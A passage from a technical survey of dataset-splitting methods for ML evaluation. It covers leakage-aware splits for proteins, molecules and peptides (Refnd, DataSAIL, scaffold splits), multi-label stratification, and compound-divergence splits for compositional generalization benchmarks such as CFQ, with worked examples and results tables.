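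*Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) proposes a test set of interactions not yet in any public database, similar to the unpublished structures used in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest. This would keep the answers out of models' pretraining data. The test set would still need confirmed non-interactions, which are much scarcer in the databases than interactions.

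## Tools that partition a similarity graph while keeping labels balanced

Bernett and colleagues partitioned the human proteome for one task, predicting protein interactions. Several groups have since written general tools that build such splits for any items whose similarity a program can measure, including drug molecules, peptides and photographs. Some of these tools also balance the labels, but for rare labels this often conflicts with keeping similar items together.

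### From a graph to a split

A similarity graph has an edge between two items when their similarity exceeds a threshold. For proteins, the usual measure is sequence identity, the percentage of positions at which two aligned sequences have the same amino acid. For small molecules, it is Tanimoto similarity, the number of chemical fragments found in both molecules divided by the number found in at least one. Two molecules with 40 and 35 fragments, 25 of them shared, have a similarity of 25/50, or 0.5.

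*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté et al., 2026) presents a tool that turns such a graph into a split. Suppose a graph has ten items, A to J. A, B, C and D are all similar to one another, and so are E, F and G. D is also similar to E, H is similar to I, and J is similar to none of the others, so the graph has 11 edges.

Refnd first finds the connected components, which are groups of nodes linked to one another by paths of edges. Here they are A to G, the pair H and I, and J alone. Refnd puts each whole component in either training or test, so no edge connects the two sets. The items in a component are not necessarily all similar. For example, A has no edge to G, but a path through D and E connects them.

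Such chains can make a component too big. With components of 7, 2 and 1 items, the only possible splits are 7:3, 8:2 and 9:1, so a 6:4 split is impossible. In a dense dataset, one component may contain nearly all the items. Refnd can therefore cut components into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups of nodes with many edges inside and few leading out. In the example, it would cut between D and E, which allows a 6:4 split with A, B, C, D, H and I in the training set and E, F, G and J in the test set.

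The edge between D and E now joins a training item to a test item. The last step, post-filtering, deletes every training item that still has an edge to a test item, here only D. That leaves five training items and four test items, with no edges between the two sets.

Lavertu and colleagues tried this on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them growing. The models had to predict the lowest concentration at which a peptide stops *E. coli* from growing. Checking every pair of peptides for similarity would take 61 million comparisons. Refnd avoids most of them by using an approximate search for each peptide's nearest neighbours, which misses a few similar pairs.

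They compared a random split, a split along clusters from the widely used program MMseqs2, and a Refnd split, both of the latter with a threshold of 50% identity. A protein language model turned each peptide into a vector, and a linear model and a small neural network learned to predict from the vectors. The training sets had the same size under all three splits. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured values over ten random seeds:

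| Model | Random | MMseqs2 clusters | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

The neural network leads by 0.065 on the random split and 0.022 on the MMseqs2 split, but trails slightly on the Refnd split. Its advantage seems to have come from peptides with close relatives in training. MMseqs2 groups sequences approximately, so many test peptides still had a training neighbour above the 50% threshold.

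A breakdown of one random split supports this explanation. The neural network's correlation was 0.498 on the 231 test peptides with no training neighbour above 50% identity, close to its result on the Refnd split. It was 0.729 on the 1,494 test peptides with a training neighbour of at least 80% identity.

Lavertu and colleagues consider the lowest scores the most realistic. The experiment can't confirm this because it includes no later batch of peptides to check the three estimates against. They also write that post-filtering removes few items, but the three parts of the Refnd split held 8,869 peptides on average, so about a fifth of the data was lost.

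### A score for leakage

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, do without a threshold. Their tool gives a split a leakage score and searches for the split with the lowest one. The score adds up the similarity of all pairs of items that the split separates:

L(π) = Σ [π(x) ≠ π(x′)] · sim(x, x′) · κ(x) · κ(x′)

The sum runs over all pairs of items x and x′. π(x) is the part that x goes to, and the bracket is 1 if the two items go to different parts and 0 otherwise. κ(x) is 1 for a single item and the number of items for a cluster. Dividing L by the total similarity of all pairs gives the scaled L, which lies between 0 and 1. If linked pairs in the ten-item example have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0, the 6:4 split separates one of 11 linked pairs, so its scaled L is 1/11, or about 0.09.

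Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the split with the lowest L is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast exact method. Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, minimum k-section, the task of dividing a graph's nodes into k equal groups with as few edges as possible between groups. If linked nodes have similarity 1, all other pairs have similarity 0, and the parts must be equal in size, then L is exactly the number of edges between groups. A fast method for finding the best split would therefore also solve minimum k-section.

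DataSAIL therefore looks for a good split rather than the best one. It groups the items into a fixed number of clusters, 50 in most of the experiments, and then assigns each cluster to a set, such as training or test, using integer linear programming, a method for finding the best set of yes-or-no decisions under given constraints. Standard software solves this quickly with so few clusters. On Tox21, a dataset of toxicity measurements, splits were good with about 50 clusters and did not improve beyond 150.

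Some datasets consist of pairs, such as a drug and a protein that may bind to each other. DataSAIL offers four main kinds of split:

- I1 holds out some drugs (or some proteins), so that they never occur in training.
- S1 holds out whole clusters of similar drugs (or proteins).
- I2 holds out both drugs and proteins, so that neither member of a test pair occurs in training.
- S2 does the same with clusters of both.

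I2 corresponds to the C3 pairs of Park and Marcotte, and S2 is stricter. Both discard every pair whose drug and protein fall on different sides of the split. If 20% of the drugs and 20% of the proteins go to the test set and the pairs are spread evenly, training keeps 64% of the pairs, the test set gets 4%, and 32% are discarded.

In the experiments, splits with a lower L generally led to lower test scores. Every model that predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins scored lowest on S2.

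### DataSAIL against published splits

In a follow-up, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, measured the leakage of splits that other researchers had published with their datasets. Some of these were ordinary random splits, while others had taken a lot of careful work. A selection of the results:

| Dataset | Published split | Scaled L, published | Scaled L, DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
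| HIV (molecules) | Scaffold | 0.331 | 0.307 |
| BBBP (molecules) | Scaffold | 0.337 | 0.287 |
| FreeSolv (molecules) | Random | 0.323 | 0.141 |
| LP-PDBBind (drug–protein pairs) | Designed against leakage | 0.448 | 0.428 |
| PLINDER (drug–protein pairs) | Designed against leakage | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| PINDER (protein pairs) | Designed against leakage | 0.0068 | 0.0140 |
| Gold standard (protein pairs) | KaHIP partition | 0.364 | 0.047 |

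The baseline for these numbers is a random 80:10:10 split. It puts two items in the same part with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so it separates 34% of pairs and its expected scaled L is 0.34. The scaffold splits, which group molecules by core structure, score 0.33 to 0.34, so they are no better than random by this measure. (The addendum's text and table differ on whether the third dataset with a scaffold split was BACE or MUV, but both score about 0.33.) The baseline depends on the proportions, so scaled L is not comparable between datasets split in different proportions.

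PINDER's own split, which was designed by comparing the proteins' structures as well as their sequences, leaks half as much as the split DataSAIL makes of the same data. A general tool can therefore do worse than a purpose-built split even on the score it minimises, partly because it only places whole clusters and does not find the true minimum.

On the gold standard, Bernett and colleagues' partition leaks less than a random assignment of the proteins in the same proportions, which would give a leakage of about 0.56. The published blocks share no closely similar sequences, so most of the remaining leakage must come from many weaker similarities. DataSAIL's split leaks much less. Joeres and colleagues did not train any model on it, so we don't know whether the accuracy of about 65% on the old split would fall. They also don't report how many interactions the new split discarded.

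A split can have a low total similarity between its parts and still contain the leaks that matter most. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 molecules with an average pairwise similarity of 0.1. The similarities between a test molecule and the 900 molecules in the other parts add up to about 90. If one of the 900 is a near-copy with a similarity of 0.95, the sum rises by only 0.85, less than 1%, but a model could still take its answer from the near-copy.

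An older measure avoids this by averaging, over the test items, the similarity to the closest training item. Joeres and colleagues call it incomplete because it counts only the largest leak for each test item and ignores the validation part. The objection holds when a model can infer the answer from many moderately similar items together, but a model that copies from the nearest example needs only one. LP-PDBBind takes the nearest-neighbour approach, with upper limits on similarity such as 50% protein identity between training and the other parts. Judging LP-PDBBind's split by total similarity favours DataSAIL, so reporting both measures would be fairer.

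### Why scaffold splits separate so little

Chemists have split molecular datasets by scaffold for years, putting all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split. A molecule's scaffold consists of its rings and the chains that connect them, without the side chains.

Grouping by scaffold can be both too coarse and too fine. Aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen all have the same scaffold, a single benzene ring, though they are quite different. Changing one carbon atom in the ring to nitrogen gives a new scaffold, so two nearly identical molecules can end up on opposite sides of the split.

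Many scaffolds also belong to only one molecule. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability*, a 2026 study of which drugs reach the brain, 2,039 molecules had 1,102 scaffolds, of which 843 occurred once. About 41% of the molecules were therefore assigned individually, much as in a random split. The model's high score on scaffold splits is thus only weak evidence that its performance is not an artefact of random splitting, though the study treats it as a sign of this. *KinDEL* (2024), which introduces a dataset of molecules tested against two proteins, reports about 300,000 scaffolds among a million compounds and uses a split by similarity clusters instead.

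Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024), in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, tested the consequences on 60 datasets, each recording how thousands of molecules affected one line of cancer cells. In a longer version, *UMAP-clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, they compared random splits, scaffold splits and two kinds of clustering using three models. All three models scored much worse when the clusters came from UMAP, which compresses the molecules' fragment lists into a few numbers. This is better evidence against scaffold splits than the leakage scores are, because it shows how much easier scaffold splits are for a model.

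Another approach, Lo-Hi, splits molecules so that no two in different parts are more similar than a set threshold. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) uses it because scaffold splits don't limit that similarity.

### Placing the rarest label first

The tools described so far determine which items must stay together. Separate research covers how to spread labels evenly between splits, which is simple when each item has one label but harder when it has several. For example, moving a photograph labeled "owl" and "snow" to balance the owl label also changes the balance of the snow label.

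One could treat every combination of labels as a class of its own, but most combinations are rare. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011), in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, give the example of a set of 8,000 photos with 7,366 different combinations. They proposed iterative stratification, which balances each label instead and starts with the rarest. It works as follows:

1. For each part, calculate how many items it should get in total and how many of each label.
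2. Pick the label with the fewest items still to place.
3. Put each of its items in the part that still needs the most items of that label. If there is a tie, choose the part with the most free space overall, and after that choose at random.
4. Subtract the item from that part's needs for every label the item has, then return to step 2.

Suppose we want to divide eight photos into two halves, X and Y. Photos 1 and 2 show owls, photos 2 to 5 show snow, and photos 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 show trees. Each half needs one photo with an owl, two with snow and three with trees. We assign the owls first, with photo 1 going to X and photo 2 to Y. Of the remaining snow photos, X gets 3 and 5 and Y gets 4. The last three photos show only trees, and putting one in X and two in Y gives each half the labels it needs.

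If the algorithm had started with the most common label, trees, followed by snow, both owl photos would have landed in the same half three times out of four, because both would already have been placed by the time it reached the owl label. A common label usually has enough items left to correct an imbalance.

Sechidis and colleagues compared iterative stratification with random division on 13 datasets. One was Corel5k, a set of 5,000 photos with 374 labels, which they divided into ten folds (the equal parts used in cross-validation). Of the 3,740 combinations of fold and label, 1,140 had no example under random division and 788 had none under iterative stratification. Some gaps are unavoidable, since a label with three photos must be missing from at least seven of the ten folds. The stratified folds differed from the intended size of 500 photos by about four.

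Because of the missing labels, macro-averaged precision was defined on only two of nine datasets with random folds, compared with five under iterative stratification.

*A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Szymański and Kajdanowicz, 2017) extended iterative stratification to pairs of labels, because some models learn which labels occur together. It places the rarest pair first and deals with single labels afterwards. On a dataset of landscape photos, an average fold lacked 71% of the label pairs under ordinary cross-validation, 31% under iterative stratification and 28% under the pair version. On Corel5k the figures were 83%, 71% and 70%. On bibtex, a dataset of bibliographic records, the pair version left slightly more pairs missing than ordinary cross-validation, 66% compared with 63%.

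### When a label sits in one cluster

Iterative stratification places items one at a time, but a split along clusters must keep each cluster together. In the earlier example with items A to J, suppose only E, F and G have the label "antifungal". The 6:4 split puts all three in the test set, so three of the four test items have a label that training lacks, and u is 75%. Moving all three to training would leave no antifungal items in the test set. We could move only E, but E has edges to F and G, so post-filtering would delete it and training would lack the label again.

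DataSAIL lets the user set a minimum for each label. Part i must contain at least

(1 − δ) · sᵢ · n

items of a label that has n items in total, where sᵢ is the part's intended share of the data and δ is the permitted relative shortfall. Joeres and colleagues used this on a Tox21 task with 6,889 molecules in one class and 942 in the other, with an 80:20 split and δ = 0.1. The test then needed at least 0.9 × 0.2 × 942, or 170, molecules of the smaller class, and training needed at least 679. The resulting split leaked less than an ordinary stratified split, and every model scored lower on it.

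If all of a label's items are in one cluster, the constraint can be met only when δ is 1, where it has no effect. The user then has to choose between covering the label on every side of the split and keeping the cluster whole. Using more clusters sometimes helps, because one of DataSAIL's 50 clusters may contain several distinct groups that could go to different sides.

Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, give priority to separation. Their method, Structure-Aware Stratified Partitioning (SASP), divides images into folds. It groups images from the same video or other known source into one unit, then links units whose average image vectors are similar. SASP never splits a connected component of this graph across folds. It assigns the large components first, using an optimisation that keeps each fold's class proportions close to those of the whole dataset,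 then fills the remaining space with the small ones.

A label confined to one component therefore stays in one fold, even if that makes the label distribution uneven. According to the paper's text, the small components also help correct imbalances, but the published pseudocode places each of them in the fold with the most free space, regardless of its labels. That step can spread a rare label unevenly if its few components are all small. Starting with the components that contain the rarest labels, as Sechidis and colleagues do with items, would be an obvious improvement.

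Patil and colleagues also checked their validation scores against separate test sets, which few studies of splitting do. The scores are mean average precision, the usual measure for detecting objects in images, out of 100. Both rows for each dataset use the same small model and ordinary training:

| Images | Split | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone footage | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| Drone footage | SASP | 30.6 | 29.2 |
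| Blood cells | Random | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Blood cells | SASP | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Wheat fields | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Wheat fields | SASP | 70.0 | 62.5 |

The test scores hardly differ between splits, but the structured validation scores are much closer to the test scores. On the wheat images, a gap of 7.5 points remains, probably because the test images came from Asian regions that were missing from the training and validation data.

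The opposite choice is to split each class separately. Larson and Shah (2026) do this in the classification experiments for *Splytters*, a library of 31 splitting methods, when the method ignores labels. Each class then appears in both training and test, so u is zero. But if a class is a single tight cluster, the method has to cut through it, which puts very similar examples in both training and test.

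### Enzymes and their substrates

*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* (Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina, 2026) reports a large effect from a two-dimensional split. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a substrate is a molecule that an enzyme converts into something else. The dataset has 12,010 enzymes and 1,354 small molecules, and the task is to predict whether a given enzyme and molecule interact.

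The original split kept enzymes out of the test if they were more than 80% identical to a training enzyme, but it did nothing about the molecules. Earlier papers on four models had reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97 on it. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues trained the models again on that split and on several DataSAIL splits. The table shows accuracy, with a rule that always answers "not interacting" for comparison:

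| Model | Original split | New enzyme clusters (S1) | New molecule clusters (S1) | Both new (S2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not interacting" | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| ESP | 0.887 | 0.865 | 0.407 | 0.545 |
| ProSmith | 0.923 | 0.865 | 0.633 | 0.581 |
| FusionESP | 0.933 | 0.889 | 0.722 | 0.728 |
| OmniESI | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.715 | 0.685 |

All four models stay well above the simple rule with new enzymes, but none reaches it with new molecule clusters or when both are new. Their AUCs on the S2 split are between 0.516 and 0.545, barely above chance.

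The differences between models in the last column are weak evidence of differences in skill. A model that predicts "interacting" at random for a share r of the pairs has an accuracy of 0.733 × (1 − r) + 0.267 × r, or 0.733 − 0.466r. FusionESP's 0.728 corresponds to an r of about 1%, and ESP's 0.545 to about 40%. FusionESP may score much higher only because it almost always predicts "not interacting".

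The fall comes from how the molecules are split, not from having less data. S2 discards pairs, but when the study divided the remaining pairs by the original method, FusionESP's accuracy was 0.916. The best AUC was 0.79 when the test molecules were new but could resemble training molecules, and it fell to 0.56 when similar molecules also had to be in the same set.

One likely reason is that the dataset has nine times as many enzymes as molecules. With 70% of the data used for training, the training set contains only about 950 different molecules, which is not much to learn chemistry from. Another likely reason is that the dataset's makers created the non-interacting pairs by combining the enzyme in each true pair with three molecules similar to its real substrate, and assuming that these do not interact. If similar molecules stay together in the split, the model has to distinguish between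 similar molecules from a family absent from its training data. Some of the assumed non-interactions may also be wrong, since chemists generally expect similar molecules to behave similarly.

The models can still help identify which known molecules a newly discovered enzyme acts on. That task requires good predictions for new enzymes, and FusionESP had an AUC of 0.912 when tested on them. The models would be almost no help in finding an enzyme to process a new drug.

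### Which similarity, and how strict?

The developers of both main tools agree that the threshold or similarity measure should depend on the intended use. Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of the items that people will give the model in practice and measuring how far each is from its nearest training item. They then recommend choosing a threshold that puts test items at about the same distances from the training items. The sample needs no labels, so it costs little to collect. Joeres and colleagues warn that their splits give overly pessimistic scores if the new items will resemble the training data.

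Chemists disagree about which splits are realistic. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that Robert Sheridan found that splits by date were the most realistic and that splits with very dissimilar test molecules were too pessimistic. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) supports scaffold splits. On data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis, they gave results closer to those of a date split than random splits did. The paper also found some evidence that date splits may be even harder than scaffold splits. Both views can be right, since a company that keeps refining one family of molecules needs an easier test than one that moves to new chemistry every year. Most public datasets have no dates, so researchers usually can't split them by date.

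According to the same survey, Pat Walters, another chemist, has criticised UMAP splits in particular. UMAP's compressed representation keeps only part of the similarity between molecules, and the clusters can differ greatly in size, which may make scores vary more from one test to the next.

A split can separate items well without being hard for a model. Larson and Shah tested a method that cuts the similarity graph at its weakest point on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. A classifier could tell the two sides apart with an AUC of 0.995, but accuracy did not fall. Sentences averaged 7.2 words on one side and 15.3 on the other, and the model handled short and long sentences equally well. Another method, which holds out the sentences farthest from the average, lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 29 points. The distances came from a language model's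 vectors, so a different language model could have produced different splits.

With 31 methods to choose from, researchers can also easily find a split that makes a model look good or bad. Larson and Shah advise them to report the score on a random split alongside the score on any other split, and to state the splitting method, its settings and the random seeds.

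## Composed questions: the same parts on both sides, new combinations in the test

The splits described so far follow links between items, such as citations or sequence similarity, but composed questions have structure within each item. "Who married the director of *Alien*?" combines a verb, a role and a film, and someone who understands all three should understand the question even if the combination is new. To test whether models can do this, researchers use the same parts in the training and test sets but hold out some combinations for the test.

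### Questions built from rules

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for this purpose, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions, each with a query that would fetch the answer from Freebase. The queries are in SPARQL, a language for searching graph databases. A model has to write the query from the question, so the query is the label. For example, the label of "Was M0 a screenwriter" is "select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}". M0 is a placeholder for a name, so the model doesn't have to learn thousands of names.

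A program generated the questions from 443 rules. Some rules build English phrases, and others turn the meaning of a phrase into SPARQL. For each question, the program records a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are rule applications and whose edges are the dependencies between them. The individual rules are the atoms, and the subgraphs that join several rule applications in a particular way are the compounds.

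Suppose the training part contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test part could then contain "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combine the same atoms into new compounds.

Keysers and colleagues set two principles for such a split:

- **Similar atoms.** Every atom in the test part also occurs in training, and about as often.
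- **Different compounds.** The frequencies of the compounds differ as much as possible between the two parts.

Without the principle of similar atoms, a low score could simply mean that some parts of the test questions were missing or rare in training. Missing labels cause the same confusion in a split along clusters.

### Measuring the differences

Write p_k for the frequency of part k in training and q_k for its frequency in the test. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap:

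C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A divergence is 1 minus this overlap. Keysers and colleagues use one exponent for atoms and another for compounds:

D_A = 1 − C_0.5 (atom divergence, over the frequencies of atoms)

D_C = 1 − C_0.1 (compound divergence, over the weighted frequencies of compounds)

With an exponent of 0.5, the training and test frequencies count equally, and any mismatch between them raises the divergence. This suits atoms, whose frequencies should match. With an exponent of 0.1, the training frequency hardly matters as long as it is not zero. This suits compounds, because a combination that appears even a few times in training is no longer new to the model.

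The weights prevent double counting. If 90% of a small subgraph's occurrences lie inside the same larger subgraph, counting both in full would count almost the same thing twice, so the small one gets a weight of 0.1 in those occurrences.

For example, suppose there are two atoms, "parent" and "sibling", and each question chains two of them, such as "Who is M0's parent's sibling?" The four possible compounds are parent's parent, sibling's sibling, parent's sibling and sibling's parent. Suppose the training questions are split evenly between "parent's parent" and "sibling's sibling", and the test questions evenly between "parent's sibling" and "sibling's parent". Each atom then makes up 50% of the atoms in both training and test, so D_A is 0. No compound occurs in both, so D_C is 1.

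Now let a share s of the training questions use the two test compounds, in equal numbers. The atoms stay at 50% each, so D_A is still 0, and the compound divergence becomes 1 − s^0.1:

| Share of training questions with a test compound (s) | D_C (exponent 0.1) | The same with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

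One percent of training questions removes almost two-thirds of the divergence. With an exponent of 0.5, the split would still look nearly as hard as one with no overlap.

### Building the split

Many splits satisfy the two principles, and checking all of them is impossible. Keysers and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts with empty training and test parts and adds questions to them in turn, each time picking the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. At some steps it also removes a question, which helps it undo poor early choices. The first question is random, so repeated runs give different splits.

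For a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, the algorithm makes D_C as large as it can while keeping D_A at or below 0.02. In the example with two atoms, a training part with 60% "parent" and 40% "sibling" would exceed that limit if the test had the reverse, because D_A would be 1 − 2√(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.0202.

The limit on D_A does not guarantee that training covers every atom. If a rule is absent from training and makes up a share m of the rule applications in the test, while the other rules keep their proportions, D_A is 1 − √(1 − m). A missing rule with a 1% share therefore raises D_A by only 0.005, but if each question uses 20 rules, that rule could occur in up to a fifth of the test questions. Coverage has to be a separate requirement, as it is in the principle of similar atoms. Even when every rule is covered, the test can use a rule at a position in a question where it never occurs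 in training.

Keysers and colleagues made three MCD splits of CFQ, each with 95,743 training questions and 11,968 each for validation and test. They used half the dataset, because a larger training set would have left less room for new compounds. The three splits have a D_C of 0.69 to 0.71. Earlier ways of testing composition have much lower values, with 0.008 for holding out whole query patterns and 0.18 for training on short queries and testing on long ones.

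### Results for the models of 2019

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of model from scratch, all standard in 2019. They also made MCD splits of SCAN, an older and simpler dataset in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. SCAN needs only 38 rules. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

| Model | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
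|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Unseen queries alone can't explain the drop. Even on the random split, 27% of the query patterns in the CFQ test had no training example, and the Transformer still got 98.5% of the questions right. The ceiling of 1 − u does not apply to these models because they write a query piece by piece. On the MCD splits, 92% to 98% of the test patterns are new, and the pieces also occur in unfamiliar combinations. On the first MCD split, 43% to 49% of the models' test outputs lacked a clause, such as the one for "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

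To see what caused the drop, Keysers and colleagues built at least three splits at each level of compound divergence, from zero to the maximum in steps of 0.1. Compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variance in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11–22%.

That relation holds over the whole range, but it predicts little about splits with similar divergence. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) notes that seven of the nine parsers then on the CFQ leaderboard did at least twice as well on the first MCD split as on the second, although their D_C is nearly the same (0.694 and 0.713). Length does not explain this either, since the gap in query length between training and test is larger on the easier split. An average over all three splits is therefore much more reliable than a result on one.

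### Tuning on a random split

Keysers and colleagues chose each model's hyperparameters, such as its size and learning rate, on a random split of CFQ rather than on the validation part of an MCD split. They kept the same settings, including the number of training steps, in every experiment.

The validation part of an MCD split contains the same kinds of new compound as its test part. Tuning on it would favour settings that happen to work for those compounds, leaking information about the test through the hyperparameters. The score would show that an architecture can be adjusted to one known change, but not that a model can cope with an unknown one. Such tuning is reasonable only if the developers know in advance which new combinations their users will ask for.

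### Questions written by people

The method requires the rules behind every question, and these aren't recorded for questions that people wrote. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, therefore look for atoms and compounds only in the queries, whose grammar is known. In a query about the longest river, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound.

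Their target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) splits also relax the condition on atoms, requiring only that each atom appear at least once in training. The algorithm begins with a random split and swaps examples until this holds. It then keeps swapping pairs between training and test as long as a swap raises the compound divergence without breaking the condition.

Shaw and colleagues applied this to GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and to Spider, whose labels are SQL queries. The table shows the accuracy of T5-Base, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on each training part. A template split holds out whole query patterns. The columns for unseen atoms show the share of test items that contain an atom missing from training.

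| Split | GeoQuery, accuracy | Spider, accuracy | GeoQuery, unseen atoms | Spider, unseen atoms | GeoQuery, D_C | Spider, D_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 82.0% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Template | 87.0% | 59.2% | 0.9% | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Length | 39.1% | 49.0% | 4.3% | 27.4% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TMCD | 54.3% | 60.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.18 |

On Spider's template split, nearly a third of the test items need an atom that training lacks. T5-Base got 53.9% of these right and 61.6% of the others. The missing atoms lowered overall accuracy by about 2.4 points, roughly a tenth of the drop from the random split. The effect is small, probably because the input lists the database's tables and columns, so the model can copy names it never had to write in training.

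Requiring only one training example per atom does little to ensure that a model has learned the atom. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, 53% of T5-Base's 201 errors involved an atom that occurred in only one training example. Some of those errors may come from the atom's rarity rather than the new combination. CFQ's stricter condition on atoms is meant to prevent this.

Results on generated data also carried over poorly to questions written by people. Shaw and colleagues built a hybrid parser that first tries a grammar learned from the training pairs and falls back on T5 when the grammar gives no answer. It scored 100% on all four SCAN splits they tried, including the MCD splits. On GeoQuery's TMCD split it scored 56.6%, only 2.3 points above T5 alone.

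The approach also works for video. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) splits kitchen videos with verbs and nouns as atoms. The training videos might show people cutting onions and washing celery, and the model would then have to predict "cut celery" in the test.

### When more divergence makes the test easier

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found a case in which accuracy rises with compound divergence (D_C). They kept the test fixed and varied the training data. In one experiment, "jump" appeared in training only as a one-word command, and the test used it in longer ones. They added up to 90 invented verbs to the training commands while keeping the total amount of data about the same, and accuracy rose from between 0% and 3% to as much as 93%. The invented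 verbs also raised D_C by creating many compounds that the test lacks. The correlation between D_C and accuracy was 0.94.

In the example with parents and siblings, D_C depends on s, the share of training questions that use a test compound. Adding other questions lowers s and raises D_C, even if the model learns something useful from them. In the "jump" case, the added examples showed that any verb can fill the same slot, so the model could treat "jump" like the other verbs.

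Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of difficulty. That seems right for comparing different training sets, but it is a weaker objection to MCD splits, which divide one fixed pool of questions and keep atom divergence (D_A) at or below 0.02. The invented verbs raised atom divergence as well as compound divergence, almost certainly beyond that limit.

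On a task from *COGS* (2020), another generated dataset, a Transformer had to understand a familiar kind of noun phrase in a new role. Its accuracy was 1.7% with the original training sentences, after a correction for dataset size, and 92.4% after Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training part. The low score came largely from the narrow training data, so it was poor evidence that Transformers in general can't do the task.

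### Pretrained language models on the same splits

Models pretrained on large amounts of text and code did much better on CFQ than the models of 2019. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the three MCD splits. The results for T5 and Codex come from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), and those for Llama come from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026).

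| Model | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 58.5 | 27.0 | 18.4 | 34.6 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 65.0 | 41.0 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on a simpler query format | 88.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.0 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 92.1 | 76.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Codex, prompted | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 |

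Drozdov and colleagues used Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI offered in 2022, without training it further. They had it break each question into simpler ones and solve these in order, using a few examples chosen for that question from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. CFQ was thus close to solved by 2022, with models far weaker than today's.

T5-3B gained 34 points when researchers trained it to write queries in a simpler format that a program can convert back to SPARQL. According to Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, over 60% of the errors that fine-tuned models made on CFQ were missing clauses, and the simpler format largely removed these errors. The 2019 models had also left out clauses. So a good part of the original drop came from the awkwardness of SPARQL rather than from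 the new combinations themselves.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model which pieces of a query are common. On a GeoQuery TMCD split, the largest T5 model generated a query for a river located in a place when the question was about a river that flows through it. The wrong sequence occurred 51 times in training and the correct one 4 times. Qiu and colleagues found that in 72% of this model's errors, the sequence it generated was more frequent in training than the correct one. This resembles the effect of label shift, but it involves the frequencies of label fragments rather than whole labels.

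Fu and Liu tried to reduce this habit with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the finished query instead of correcting each word. It added 2 to 3 points on CFQ. Most of the gain on the third split came from ranking the right answer first. When they drew ten answers per question, the ordinary fine-tuned model's ten included the correct one 83.3% of the time, about the same as for the other models.

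Their models still scored only 12% to 23% on SCAN's length split, which trains on short action sequences and tests on long ones. Drozdov and colleagues note that a prompted model had reached 99.7% on SCAN by 2022 with only 14 worked examples, so the low scores reflect fine-tuning small models on short sequences and not a limit of language models.

### Had pretraining already covered the compounds?

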